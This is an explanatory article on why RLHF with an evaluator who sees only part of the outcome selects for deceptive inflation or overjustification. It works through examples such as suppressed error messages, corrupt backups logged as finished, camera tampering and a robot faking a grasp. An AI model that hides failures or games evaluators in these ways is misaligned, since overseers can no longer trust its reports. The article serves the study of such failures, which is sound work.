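# When RLHF with a partly informed evaluator must produce deception or overjustification

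## How RLHF learns from an evaluator's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person, the evaluator, compares two examples of what the system did and picks the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to behave in the ways that evaluators pick. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use RLHF or a variant of it. Suppose a software assistant installs packages on a user's computer. It can run an installation command normally, in which case a failure leaves an error message in the log, or it can add a few characters to the command that suppress the message. The user reads only the log, where a failed installation with a suppressed error looks the same as one that the assistant never attempted.

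Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If a given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator, and training settles on an inferior policy over a truly optimal one, then the inferior policy must have at least one of two faults. One is that it leads the evaluator to overestimate its results by more than the optimal policy would (deceptive inflation). The other is that it gives up real value while leading the evaluator to underestimate its results by less (overjustification).

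### States, policies and returns

The theorem uses standard terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. The installation task illustrates all of them. In Lang and colleagues' version, the assistant has to install graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors.

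A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "drivers in place, CUDA not yet attempted". An *action* is something the system can do in a state, such as running the CUDA installer. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, with the drivers in place, the installer might succeed half the time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the system taking each action in each state. Two examples are "install the drivers, try CUDA, then stop" and "install the drivers, then stop".

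Episodes have a *finite horizon*, meaning they end after a set number of steps. Here the number is three, so every episode passes through four states, counting the starting state. This sequence is called the *trajectory*. If the assistant stops early, the episode stays in its end state for the remaining steps.

The *reward* is a number attached to each state, and it expresses how good that state is by the evaluator's own standards. In the example the state with drivers newly installed has reward 1, a successful CUDA installation 10, and a failed one with a visible error −5. The starting state and the end state have reward 0. Adding the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*, written G. (Many treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that they count for less. In this example γ is 1 and has no effect.)

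| What happened | Rewards in order | Return G |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 0, 1, 10, 0 | 11 |
| Drivers installed, then stopped | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed | 0, 1, −5, 0 | −4 |

The *value* of a policy, written J, is the average return of the trajectories it produces. If the chance of success is one half, the policy that tries CUDA has value ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, while the policy that stops after the drivers has value 1. Trying is better whenever the chance of success exceeds one third. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value.

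### From choices to numbers

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function by hand. For many tasks nobody knows how to do that, but most people can recognise a good result. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using only human judgements of this kind. Their method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by a neural network. In the second, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The third process adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the judgements collected so far.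 The policy then continues training on the new predictions.

Learning from comparisons can take little human time. According to OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The evaluator spent less than an hour on them, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

To turn choices into numbers, the method needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: the evaluator tends to choose the trajectory with the higher return, but makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the two returns are close. As a formula,

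P(first preferred) = σ(β × [G(first) − G(second)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The positive parameter β measures how reliably the evaluator's choices follow the returns. When β is near zero, the evaluator chooses almost at random, and mistakes become rare as β grows.

Suppose β is 0.2, and the evaluator compares stopping after the drivers (return 1) with a failed CUDA installation (return −4). The returns differ by 5, and 0.2 × 5 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.731, so the evaluator picks stopping about 73% of the time. The difference between a successful CUDA installation and stopping is 10, so the evaluator picks the successful installation about 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often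 the stronger one wins.

### What unlimited comparisons settle

The sigmoid never gives the same probability for two different inputs, so the calculation also runs backwards. Anyone who knows the probability P with which an evaluator prefers one trajectory to another can recover the difference in return:

G(first) − G(second) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

A probability of 0.731 gives odds of about 2.72, a logarithm of 1 and a difference of 5, as it should. If the evaluator repeats each comparison enough times, the frequencies of their choices come arbitrarily close to these probabilities.

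*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) bases its identifiability result on this inversion. Any trajectory can serve as a reference, and comparing another trajectory with it gives the difference between their returns. Together, these differences determine the return function up to an additive constant, the reference's own return, which can't be learned from comparisons. In the installation example, if the reference is "stopped after the drivers" and its unknown return is c, the comparisons show that success is worth c + 10 and failure c − 5.

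The unknown constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. With a success chance of one half, trying CUDA has value c + 2.5 and stopping has value c, so trying is better whatever c is. In general, adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every policy's value, so the order of the policies doesn't change. If β is also unknown, the comparisons determine the differences in return only up to a positive factor, which also leaves the order unchanged. Lang and colleagues restate the result as their Proposition 3.1 and conclude that when the evaluator sees everything, Boltzmann-rational comparisons completely determine the optimal policy.

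This makes full observation the baseline. If the evaluator sees whole trajectories, chooses according to the formula and gives unlimited comparisons, a policy that is best by the learned returns is also best by the true ones. Under those conditions, an assistant cannot gain by suppressing errors unless the evaluator truly does not mind suppressed errors. Any systematic preference for appearances that arises when the evaluator sees only part of the trajectory must therefore come from the missing observations, since nothing else in the model has changed.

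The idealized baseline assumes that the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that such an evaluator is more informative than one who never does, because an infallible evaluator reveals only the order of the trajectories. In the example, the order is success, then stopping, then failure, which fits returns of 11, 1 and −4 as well as it fits returns of 2, 1 and −100. If trying CUDA has even odds of success, its expected return is 3.5 under the first set of numbers, so the assistant should try it. Under the second set, its expected return is −49, so the assistant should stop. The rate of mistakes shows *how much* better one trajectory is than another, and the best policy can depend on this when outcomes involve chance.

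The other assumption is that the formula describes the evaluator correctly. Real people misclick or lose attention however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance of a random answer to the plain sigmoid. In the installation example, a learner that ignored such lapses would estimate the gaps of 5 and 10 as roughly 4.4 and 8.4. It would then stop attempting CUDA at a success chance of 34 per cent, where trying is still slightly worthwhile. This small departure from the formula causes a small error, but larger departures can do more damage. Lang and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality is false of actual people. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. Skalse and colleagues name limited data and a wrong choice model as open problems for their own result.

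### Returns and rewards

RLHF uses the comparisons to recover the return function, which scores whole trajectories. The reward function scores single states, and different reward functions can produce identical returns. Every trajectory in the installation task has four states and begins in the same one. Adding 2 to the reward of every state therefore raises each return by 8, and so does adding 8 to the reward of the starting state alone. The two altered reward functions differ at every state, but they can't be distinguished from each other or from the original by comparing full trajectories.

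Skalse and colleagues determined the exact extent of this freedom for endless episodes, a discount factor γ below 1, and rewards on the transitions between states. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s (zero for states where nothing further happens) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state. If Φ has the same value in all possible starting states, every return shifts by the same constant and the comparisons stay the same. Apart from potential shaping of this kind, the comparisons leave undetermined only the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach.

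This gap is harmless when training a policy in a fixed environment, since a policy's value depends on the reward function only through the returns. It can matter when someone reuses a learned reward function in another environment, where episodes may include transitions that the comparisons gave no information about. Comparing shorter pieces of behaviour closes much of this gap. If the evaluator also compares fragments of any length, including a single transition against no transition at all, the choices determine the reward of every possible transition. Christiano and colleagues compared fragments, but only clips of a second or two. They noted that their data left the overall level of the rewards undetermined, and they normalized the predictions to an average of zero.

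### Evaluators who see only part

Evaluators often see less than a whole trajectory. Lang and colleagues point out that a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages the system consulted, and that OpenAI's privacy policy permits training on such feedback.

This problem appeared in the earliest experiments. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object had instead learned to place its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem in that case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

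Four years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. It searches for plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to human judges, and some of those plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The researchers considered adding more cameras and sensors but were unwilling to rely on that, since a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat them all. Both accounts describe the danger informally, without giving a mathematical condition under which training on comparisons must go wrong.

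To state such a condition, Lang and colleagues add two terms to the vocabulary above. The *observation function* specifies what the evaluator sees in each state. In the installation task, it maps each state to a line in the log or to no line at all. It is *deterministic* if a given state always produces the same observation. Several states can still look identical to the evaluator, as "CUDA failed, error suppressed" and "finished" do when neither adds a line to the log. Only the evaluator is limited to these observations, while the policy acts on the full state.

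The evaluator's *belief* gives, for each sequence of observations, a probability to every trajectory that could have produced it. A user whose log confirms the driver installation and then shows nothing more might put 90 per cent on "the assistant stopped there" and 10 per cent on "CUDA failed and the error was suppressed". A more suspicious user might reverse the figures. If the observations show the entire state and the belief gives probability one to the trajectory that occurred, the model reduces to the fully observed case. The theorem requires almost nothing of the belief. The probabilities must add up to one, but they need not be accurate or come from sound reasoning. The model still assumes more than human evaluators can be expected to do, since Lang and colleagues concede that in a complex environment people form beliefs about a few features of what happened, and hardly about complete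 sequences of states.

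## What RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

Suppose an assistant has to back up a user's files, and the user evaluates it by reading only the log. A usable backup has a return of 10 and a corrupt one has a return of 0, but the log reads "backup finished" in both cases. The assistant can instead save just the most important files, which has a return of 5 and makes the log read "partial backup".

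### Choosing by expected return

A user who reads "backup finished" can't compare true returns because they don't know whether the backup is usable or corrupt. Lang and colleagues assume that the user compares expected returns instead. B(t | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to trajectory t after seeing the observations o. If the user assigns a probability of 0.7 to a usable backup, "backup finished" has an expected return of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The usable and corrupt backups both get this score because the user sees the same log in both cases.

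This score is the *apparent return*, written G_obs. If O(s) stands for the observations that trajectory s produces, then

G_obs(s) = the sum, over all trajectories t, of B(t | O(s)) × G(t).

The choice formula keeps its shape, with apparent returns in place of true ones:

P(first preferred) = σ(β × [G_obs(first) − G_obs(second)]).

With β at 0.5, the user prefers "backup finished" to "partial backup" with probability σ(0.5 × 2), or about 73%, whether the finished backup is usable or corrupt. A user who could inspect the files would prefer a usable backup to the partial one about 92% of the time, and a corrupt backup to the partial one about 8% of the time.

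The choice formula uses only one number for each log, and an evaluator can arrive at that number without a belief about complete trajectories. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model an evaluator who thinks in features, such as "the backup is usable". The evaluator judges how strongly each feature is present, multiplies that by how much they care about the feature, and adds up the results. A user who values a usable backup at 10 and believes in it to degree 0.7 again arrives at 7. This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard for them to check.

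### What the learner infers

Naive RLHF fits a return function Ĝ to these choices as if the evaluator had seen whole trajectories. The derivation in Lang and colleagues' appendix compares the other trajectories with an arbitrary fixed trajectory r, and takes four steps.

1. The evaluator prefers s to r with probability P = σ(β × [G_obs(s) − G_obs(r)]).
2. The learner's model of the same choice is P = σ(β × [Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(r)]).
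3. Inverting the sigmoid, as in the fully observed case, shows that the two expressions in square brackets are equal: Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(r) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(r).
4. Therefore Ĝ(s) = G_obs(s) + [Ĝ(r) − G_obs(r)]. The last bracket doesn't involve s, so it is the same constant for every trajectory.

The learner recovers the apparent return, up to a constant. In the backup example, with the partial backup as r, the user prefers the usable backup to r 73% of the time. This gives log-odds of 1, and dividing by 0.5 gives a difference of 2. The user also prefers the corrupt backup to r 73% of the time, so the learner infers the same difference for it. The true differences are +5 for the usable backup and −5 for the corrupt one.

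The developers could not detect this from the comparisons. The user makes the same choices as someone who sees every trajectory in full and values a corrupt backup at 7. The fitted function predicts these choices perfectly, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate of G_obs more precise.

### Which policy training selects

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average learned return. The average of G_obs over a policy's trajectories is its *apparent value*, J_obs. As before, the unknown constant doesn't affect the ranking. So when observations are deterministic and comparisons are unlimited, the optimal policies according to RLHF are those that maximise J_obs (Lang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1).

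How far this ranking can depart from the true one depends on what the system can do. Suppose the assistant has a fast method that always ends with "backup finished" in the log but corrupts the files 60% of the time. It also has a thorough method that produces a usable backup 90% of the time and otherwise stops and logs "backup failed", which gives a return of 0.

| Method | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
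|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 7 |
| Thorough | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |
| Partial backup | 5 | 5 |

Naive RLHF selects the fast method, the worst of the three. The thorough method scores lower because the user sees its failures but can't tell its successes from the fast method's corrupt files.

A more sceptical user doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the user assigns a probability of only 0.4 to the backup being usable, which is correct for the fast method. The apparent values are then 4 for the fast method, 3.6 for the thorough one and 5 for the partial backup, so training selects the partial backup. At any probability above zero, the thorough method's apparent value is nine tenths of the fast method's, so it is never the highest.

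Changing how the evaluator chooses doesn't solve the problem either. The thorough method could outscore the fast one only if the user preferred "backup failed" to "backup finished". But then an assistant able to fail on purpose would score even higher by failing every time. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that in some environments, no pattern of choices, Boltzmann-rational or otherwise, leads naive RLHF to the best policy.

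A user who knew which method the assistant was using would assign a probability of 0.4 to a usable backup after the fast method and 1 after the thorough one. The apparent values would then match the true values of 4 and 9. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general: J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates their belief by Bayes' rule. They consider this case unrealistic. In their main model, the evaluator's belief depends only on the observations, and the same observations lead to the same belief even as training changes the policy that produces them.

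### What the derivation assumes

The fixed belief and the sigmoid choice formula are assumptions about the evaluator. The argument also needs the following.

- The evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, and these cover all the trajectories. With finite data the learner has only estimates of the probabilities, and none for trajectories that the evaluator never compared.
- Observations are deterministic.
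- The learner can fit any return function.
- Optimisation is exact: reinforcement learning finds a policy with the highest possible learned value.
- The policy sees the full state. It can therefore act differently in two situations that the evaluator can't tell apart.
- Observations depend on states and never directly on the system's actions.

No actual training run meets all of these conditions, if only because evaluators have limited time.

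The freedom to fit any return function matters because apparent returns don't always break down into rewards for single states, even when the true returns do. Suppose an assistant either runs a backup that leaves no line in the log (worth 10 if it works and 0 if not) or visibly skips it (worth 0). The computer then either restarts normally or shows a disk warning, and neither event has any value in itself. If the log shows nothing, a sensible user believes the backup worked with probability 0.9 after a normal restart and 0.2 after a warning. The apparent returns are therefore 9 and 2 with a silent backup, and 0 either way with a skipped one. Replacing the warning with a normal restart adds 7 after a silent backup and nothing after a skipped one, but with one reward per state it would have to add the same amount in both cases. A learner restricted to such rewards can't represent these returns,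 so the four steps no longer determine what it will learn. Lang and colleagues assume an unrestricted learner in their proof, but they fitted one reward per state in their small experiments.

The condition on actions still lets an assistant influence the log by bringing about a different state, as when it suppresses an error message and the system ends up in the state "failed, error suppressed". The condition excludes only logs that differ between two runs through identical states. Lang and colleagues leave direct reports out of their analysis, such as when an AI system that manages someone's assets assures them that the assets are growing when they are not. Lang and Forré's later framework can include such reports, because its trajectories contain actions as well as states, and what the evaluator observes can depend on the whole trajectory.

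### Why random observations break the argument

Suppose one trajectory's log loads only 30% of the time. When it loads, the evaluator sees an excellent result and expects a return of 20. Otherwise they see a blank page and expect 0. The average apparent return is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6. Let β be 1, and let the evaluator compare this trajectory with one that always looks worth 5. They prefer the first trajectory almost every time its log loads and almost never when it doesn't, or about 30% of the time overall. The learner has no access to what the evaluator saw, so it converts the overall rate into log-odds of about −0.8 and infers a return of about 5 − 0.8 = 4.2.

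If the evaluator instead compares the unreliable log with a trajectory that always looks worth 15, it again prefers the log about 30% of the time, and the learner infers a return of about 14.1. No single inferred return fits both comparisons, so Ĝ can't equal G_obs plus a constant.

The error arises because the learner has only the average choice rate, so it averages before taking the logarithm. Taking the log-odds separately for each thing the evaluator might see, and then averaging, gives 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × (−5) = 1 for the first comparison, and hence the correct figure of 6. Lang and colleagues note that the logarithm can't be exchanged with the expectation, so they limit Proposition 4.1 to deterministic observations.

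Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* that indicates what the learner does in such a case. They study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the evaluator's choices but is missing from the learner's input. Their main examples are the evaluator's identity and instructions, but whether the log loaded also fits the definition. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a small penalty on large scores, the standard learner ranks the options by *Borda count*, an option's average probability of winning against all the options (counting a comparison with itself as one half).

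In the example, the unreliable log has a Borda count of about 0.37, the trajectory that looks worth 5 has about 0.40, and the one that looks worth 15 has about 0.73. The unreliable log ranks last, although its average apparent return is 6, higher than the second trajectory's 5. Partial observation still distorts training here, but the policy that training selects need not maximise J_obs, so a proof that starts from J_obs doesn't cover this case. One way to restore the proof is to make "log loaded" part of the state and give the learner that information, which makes the observations deterministic again.

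### Training without a separate return function

Many developers skip the step of fitting a return function and train the policy on the comparisons directly. Lang and colleagues extend their argument to these methods through *inverse preference learning*, which Hejna and Sadigh (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. The method works with a Q-function, which gives the return that a policy can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function:

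reward = Q(state, action) − γ × expected value of the next state.

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state has an expected value of 8 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. Inverse preference learning puts this expression for the reward into the sigmoid choice formula and adjusts the Q-function until it predicts the evaluator's comparisons. It alternates between this fitting and improving the policy. Hejna and Sadigh prove that the process converges to an optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the comparisons, given a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm and a regularisation term that makes the best fit unique. The method therefore still has a reward function, which the Q-function implies. Lang and colleagues conclude that the implied return function is G_obs if the comparisons come from an evaluator who saw only part of each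 trajectory.

This conclusion may not hold exactly for tasks with many steps. Inverse preference learning assigns rewards to state-action pairs, so it can match G_obs exactly only if G_obs can be broken down into such rewards. The regularisation term also shifts the fit slightly.

The breakdown into steps is no obstacle in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Hejna and Sadigh show to be the one-step case of their method. In DPO a prompt x is the state and a complete response y is the only action. There is no next state, so the Q-value is the reward, and each response can have any score at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective for language models: maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training. Let π₀ be that starting model and τ the weight of the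 penalty. The best policy is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives τ × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the evaluator compares two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in reward depends only on the policy and the starting model. DPO substitutes this difference into the choice formula and trains the policy to predict the evaluator's choices.

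The backup example shows the effect if its three outcomes are treated as three responses to one prompt, with the assistant's work on the files as the part the user doesn't see. Suppose the starting model gives each response a probability of one third, β and τ are both 1, and the user's belief stays at 0.7. With unlimited comparisons, DPO then assigns a probability of about 47% to the usable backup, 47% to the corrupt one and 6% to the partial one. The apparent value rises from 6.33 to 6.87, while the true value stays at 5. If the user could inspect the files, the usable backup would get more than 99%.

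Training preserves the starting model's ratio between the usable and the corrupt backup, because the user's choices contain no information about which is which. The partial backup keeps its 6% because DPO still applies the penalty through the starting model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. DPO therefore maximises J_obs minus this penalty, whereas Proposition 4.1 concerns policies that maximise J_obs itself. The gap closes as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.2, the partial backup's share is about 2 in 100,000.

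## The theorem that one of two failures must occur

In the backup example, naive RLHF selects the fast method, which looks worth 7 but is worth only 4. The user overrates it by 3 on net, because they overrate its corrupt backups by more than they underrate its usable ones. Lang and colleagues measure these two mistakes separately, and their theorem concerns what must happen to them when training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't.

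### Two kinds of error

The *overestimation error* of a trajectory s is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return falls short:

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A policy's errors, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), are the averages of these amounts over the trajectories it produces. A policy can have both errors, even though a single trajectory can't, because the evaluator may overrate some of the policy's trajectories and underrate others.

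A user who thinks a finished backup has a 0.7 chance of being usable expects a return of 7 from it. They overestimate the return of a corrupt backup by 7 and underestimate that of a usable one by 3. The fast method corrupts the files 60% of the time, so its overestimation error is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and its underestimation error is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The thorough method either produces a usable backup or reports that it failed, so the user never overestimates its return.

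| Method | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation E⁺ | Underestimation E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 7 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Thorough | 9 | 6.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Partial backup | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both errors concern only the return, so they leave out facts that the evaluator doesn't care about. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained this choice to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A robot that read a phone book aloud would leave its owner with more accurate beliefs than a robot that stood still, but that doesn't make the motionless robot deceptive.

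The drawback is that an evaluator can have a completely wrong picture and still have no error. If they think a backup is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, when it is actually certain to be worth 5, both errors are zero.

### Inflating and justifying

Whether a policy raises or lowers the evaluator's error is judged against a reference policy, which in the theorem is a truly optimal one. Emmons described this as a counterfactual comparison between the evaluator's error under the policy that training produced and the error they would have made under the policy that serves them best.

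A policy can raise or lower each of two errors, overestimation and underestimation. Lang and colleagues call raising overestimation *inflating* and lowering underestimation *justifying*.

| | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | Inflating: the assistant hides a failure | The assistant hides a success |
| Lower it | The assistant reveals a failure | Justifying: the assistant shows a success that the evaluator doubted |

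Inflating and justifying both make a policy look better relative to what it is worth. The other two changes do the opposite, so training on appearances doesn't favour them, though they can occur as side effects. For example, switching from the partial backup to the fast method raises underestimation from 0 to 1.2, because the fast method produces some usable backups and the user doubts them.

Neither inflating nor justifying is enough by itself to count as a failure. Lang and colleagues add a further condition to each.

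- A policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to the reference if it has higher overestimation error and higher apparent value: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- A policy exhibits *overjustification* relative to the reference if it has lower underestimation error and lower true value: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Emmons illustrated both failures with an example from his childhood. His parents told him to clean the house when he wanted to play outside. If he swept the dirt under the couch, the house looked cleaner than it was, which is deceptive inflation. If he took a detour through the living room with the broom so his parents could see him working, that is overjustification. The detour slowed the cleaning and interrupted their television, but it gave them a truer idea of how much he was doing.

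### When information costs too much

Lang and colleagues explain why better information can be listed as a failure with the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the two have no time left to plan.

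An advisor could encourage this without meaning to. Suppose the work is worth 10, and after a 15-minute summary the advisor values it at 8. Planning adds 1, which the advisor sees, so the short report has a true return of 11 and an apparent return of 9. After a full hour of reporting, the advisor values the work at 10, but there is no planning, so both returns are 10. Underestimation has fallen from 2 to 0, and true value has fallen by 1. An advisor who rewarded the student based on how good each meeting seemed would reward the longer report.

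If planning were worth 4, the full hour would still be overjustification, because true value would fall from 14 to 10. But the advisor's estimate would also fall, from 12 to 10, so they would reward the shorter report. Training therefore doesn't necessarily favour behaviour that meets the definition of overjustification.

Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where someone gives something up to prove that they have a good quality. Emmons said that the signaller bears the loss in costly signalling, whereas in overjustification the evaluator loses true value and the system gets a higher score. Filan also pointed out that people who worry about what an AI system is doing might welcome one that makes an effort to keep them informed. Emmons agreed that overjustification isn't necessarily a new danger, and described it as a trade-off between good results and knowledge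 of them, both of which people want.

Deceptive inflation does not require a policy to have lower true value, so it can occur without any loss to the evaluator. Suppose the assistant can make either the partial backup or a full backup that has even odds of being usable. Both are worth 5 on average, but the full backup looks worth 7. Its overestimation error is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so it exhibits deceptive inflation relative to the partial backup even though both policies are truly optimal.

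### The theorem and its proof

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic. If a policy π_obs is optimal according to naive RLHF but not truly optimal, and a policy π* is truly optimal but not optimal according to naive RLHF, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The main step is a lemma (D.2 in the appendix) that applies to any two policies, π and π_ref, where π looks better than π_ref but is actually worse.

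1. For every trajectory, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). If the apparent return is higher, E⁺ is the difference and E⁻ is zero. If the apparent return is lower, E⁺ is zero and E⁻ is the shortfall, so subtracting it gives the difference with the correct sign. If the returns are equal, everything is zero.
2. Averaging both sides over the trajectories that π produces gives E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).
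3. The same equation holds for π_ref. Subtracting it from the equation for π and rearranging gives

 [E⁺(π) − E⁺(π_ref)] + [E⁻(π_ref) − E⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π_ref)] + [J(π_ref) − J(π)].

4. Because π looks better and is truly worse, both brackets on the right are positive. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets must be positive too.
5. If the bracket with E⁺ is positive, π has higher overestimation error than π_ref, and it has higher apparent value by assumption. This is deceptive inflation. If the bracket with E⁻ is positive, π has lower underestimation error, and it has lower true value by assumption. This is overjustification.

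The equation in step 3 means that the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation equals the gain in apparent value plus the loss of true value. When the reference maximizes true value, this loss is the regret.

The theorem follows because π_obs and π* meet the lemma's two conditions. With deterministic observations, a policy is optimal under naive RLHF if it maximises J_obs. So π_obs has the highest possible apparent value and π* doesn't, which makes π_obs look better than π*. Likewise, π* has the highest possible true value and π_obs doesn't, so π_obs is actually worse.

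The backup example gives three comparisons for checking the equation. In one, the sceptical user expects a return of only 4 from a finished backup, and training on that user's comparisons selects the partial backup. The user underestimates the return from a usable backup by 6 and from the thorough method by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average, but judges the partial backup correctly.

| Comparison | Rise in E⁺ | Fall in E⁻ | Gain in J_obs | Loss of J |
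|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast instead of thorough | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Partial instead of thorough, sceptical user | 0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Fast instead of partial | 4.2 | −1.2 | 2 | 1 |

In each row, the two changes in error add up to the same total as the two changes in value. The totals are 5.7, 5.4 and 3 respectively. Compared with the thorough method, the fast method shows both failures. With the sceptical user, only overjustification occurs, because the assistant gives up 4 in true value for a result that the user can confirm from the log. Compared with the partial backup, the fast method shows only deceptive inflation.

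The fast method meets the definition of overjustification relative to the thorough method, but it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of the word, because the assistant shows the user nothing extra. Underestimation falls from 2.7 to 1.2 only because the fast method produces fewer usable backups for the user to doubt. Lang and colleagues say their definitions apply to the net effect, and that particular trajectories may become more or less likely regardless of how the evaluator judges them. A finding of overjustification therefore shows that underestimation and true value both fell, but not that the system did anything extra to inform the evaluator.

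### The size of the failure

Because step 3 is an equation, it also shows that a large regret requires a large change in at least one of the two errors. For example, if the best policy is worth 5 more than the selected one, the rise in overestimation and the fall in underestimation must add up to at least 5, so at least one of them must be 2.5 or more.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem in this quantitative form to motivate a training method with an added monitor. They combine the two errors into a single evaluation error, Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π), and write

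Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

The evaluation error is 3 for the fast method and −2.7 for the thorough one, so the left side is 5.7 and the right side is 5. The difference of 0.7 is the gain in apparent value, which cannot be negative because π_obs has the highest apparent value available.

Li and colleagues' inequality shows how much the evaluator's judgement must shift in favour of the inferior policy, but not which failure has occurred. It holds both for a credulous user who gets corrupt backups and for a sceptical user who gets partial ones. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the two errors separately.

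The result is partly true by definition. A policy's apparent value can rise relative to its true value only through more overestimation or less underestimation, so if an inferior policy looks better than the best one, one of those changes must have happened. The theorem's claim about RLHF is that training selects the policy with the highest apparent value.

### What depends on RLHF and what doesn't

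The lemma applies however the inferior policy was chosen. The same equation holds if a manager compares two finished backup programs by their logs and buys the one that looks better but works worse. Emmons told Filan that he expected the trade-off to appear wherever a process maximises how good people believe the outcome to be, though he wanted to check the mathematics first. The proof supports his expectation because it uses no property of RLHF. It also doesn't require the apparent return to come from a belief, so any score can replace G_obs.

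The lemma doesn't require deterministic observations either. If a state can produce different observations, Lang and colleagues define G_obs(s) as the average of the returns that the evaluator would expect after each of them, and the five steps still hold. The theorem does require them, because otherwise naive RLHF may select a policy that doesn't maximise J_obs.

In a variation on the earlier unreliable log example, the theorem fails for this reason. The log loads 30% of the time. The evaluator expects a return of 20 if it loads and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 6. Suppose this trajectory's true return is 6, and the assistant's only alternative has a true return of 5, which the evaluator always estimates correctly. Trajectories with true returns of 20 and 0 occur only in other episodes where the assistant has no choice to make.

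The best policy takes the trajectory with the unreliable log, but at β = 1 the evaluator prefers that trajectory to the alternative only about 30% of the time. The learner's ranking in such cases depends on the Borda count across all four trajectories, which is about 0.40 for the best policy's trajectory and about 0.55 for the alternative. Training therefore selects the alternative, whose value is lower by 1. Yet apparent value equals true value under both policies, so all the errors are zero and neither failure occurs.

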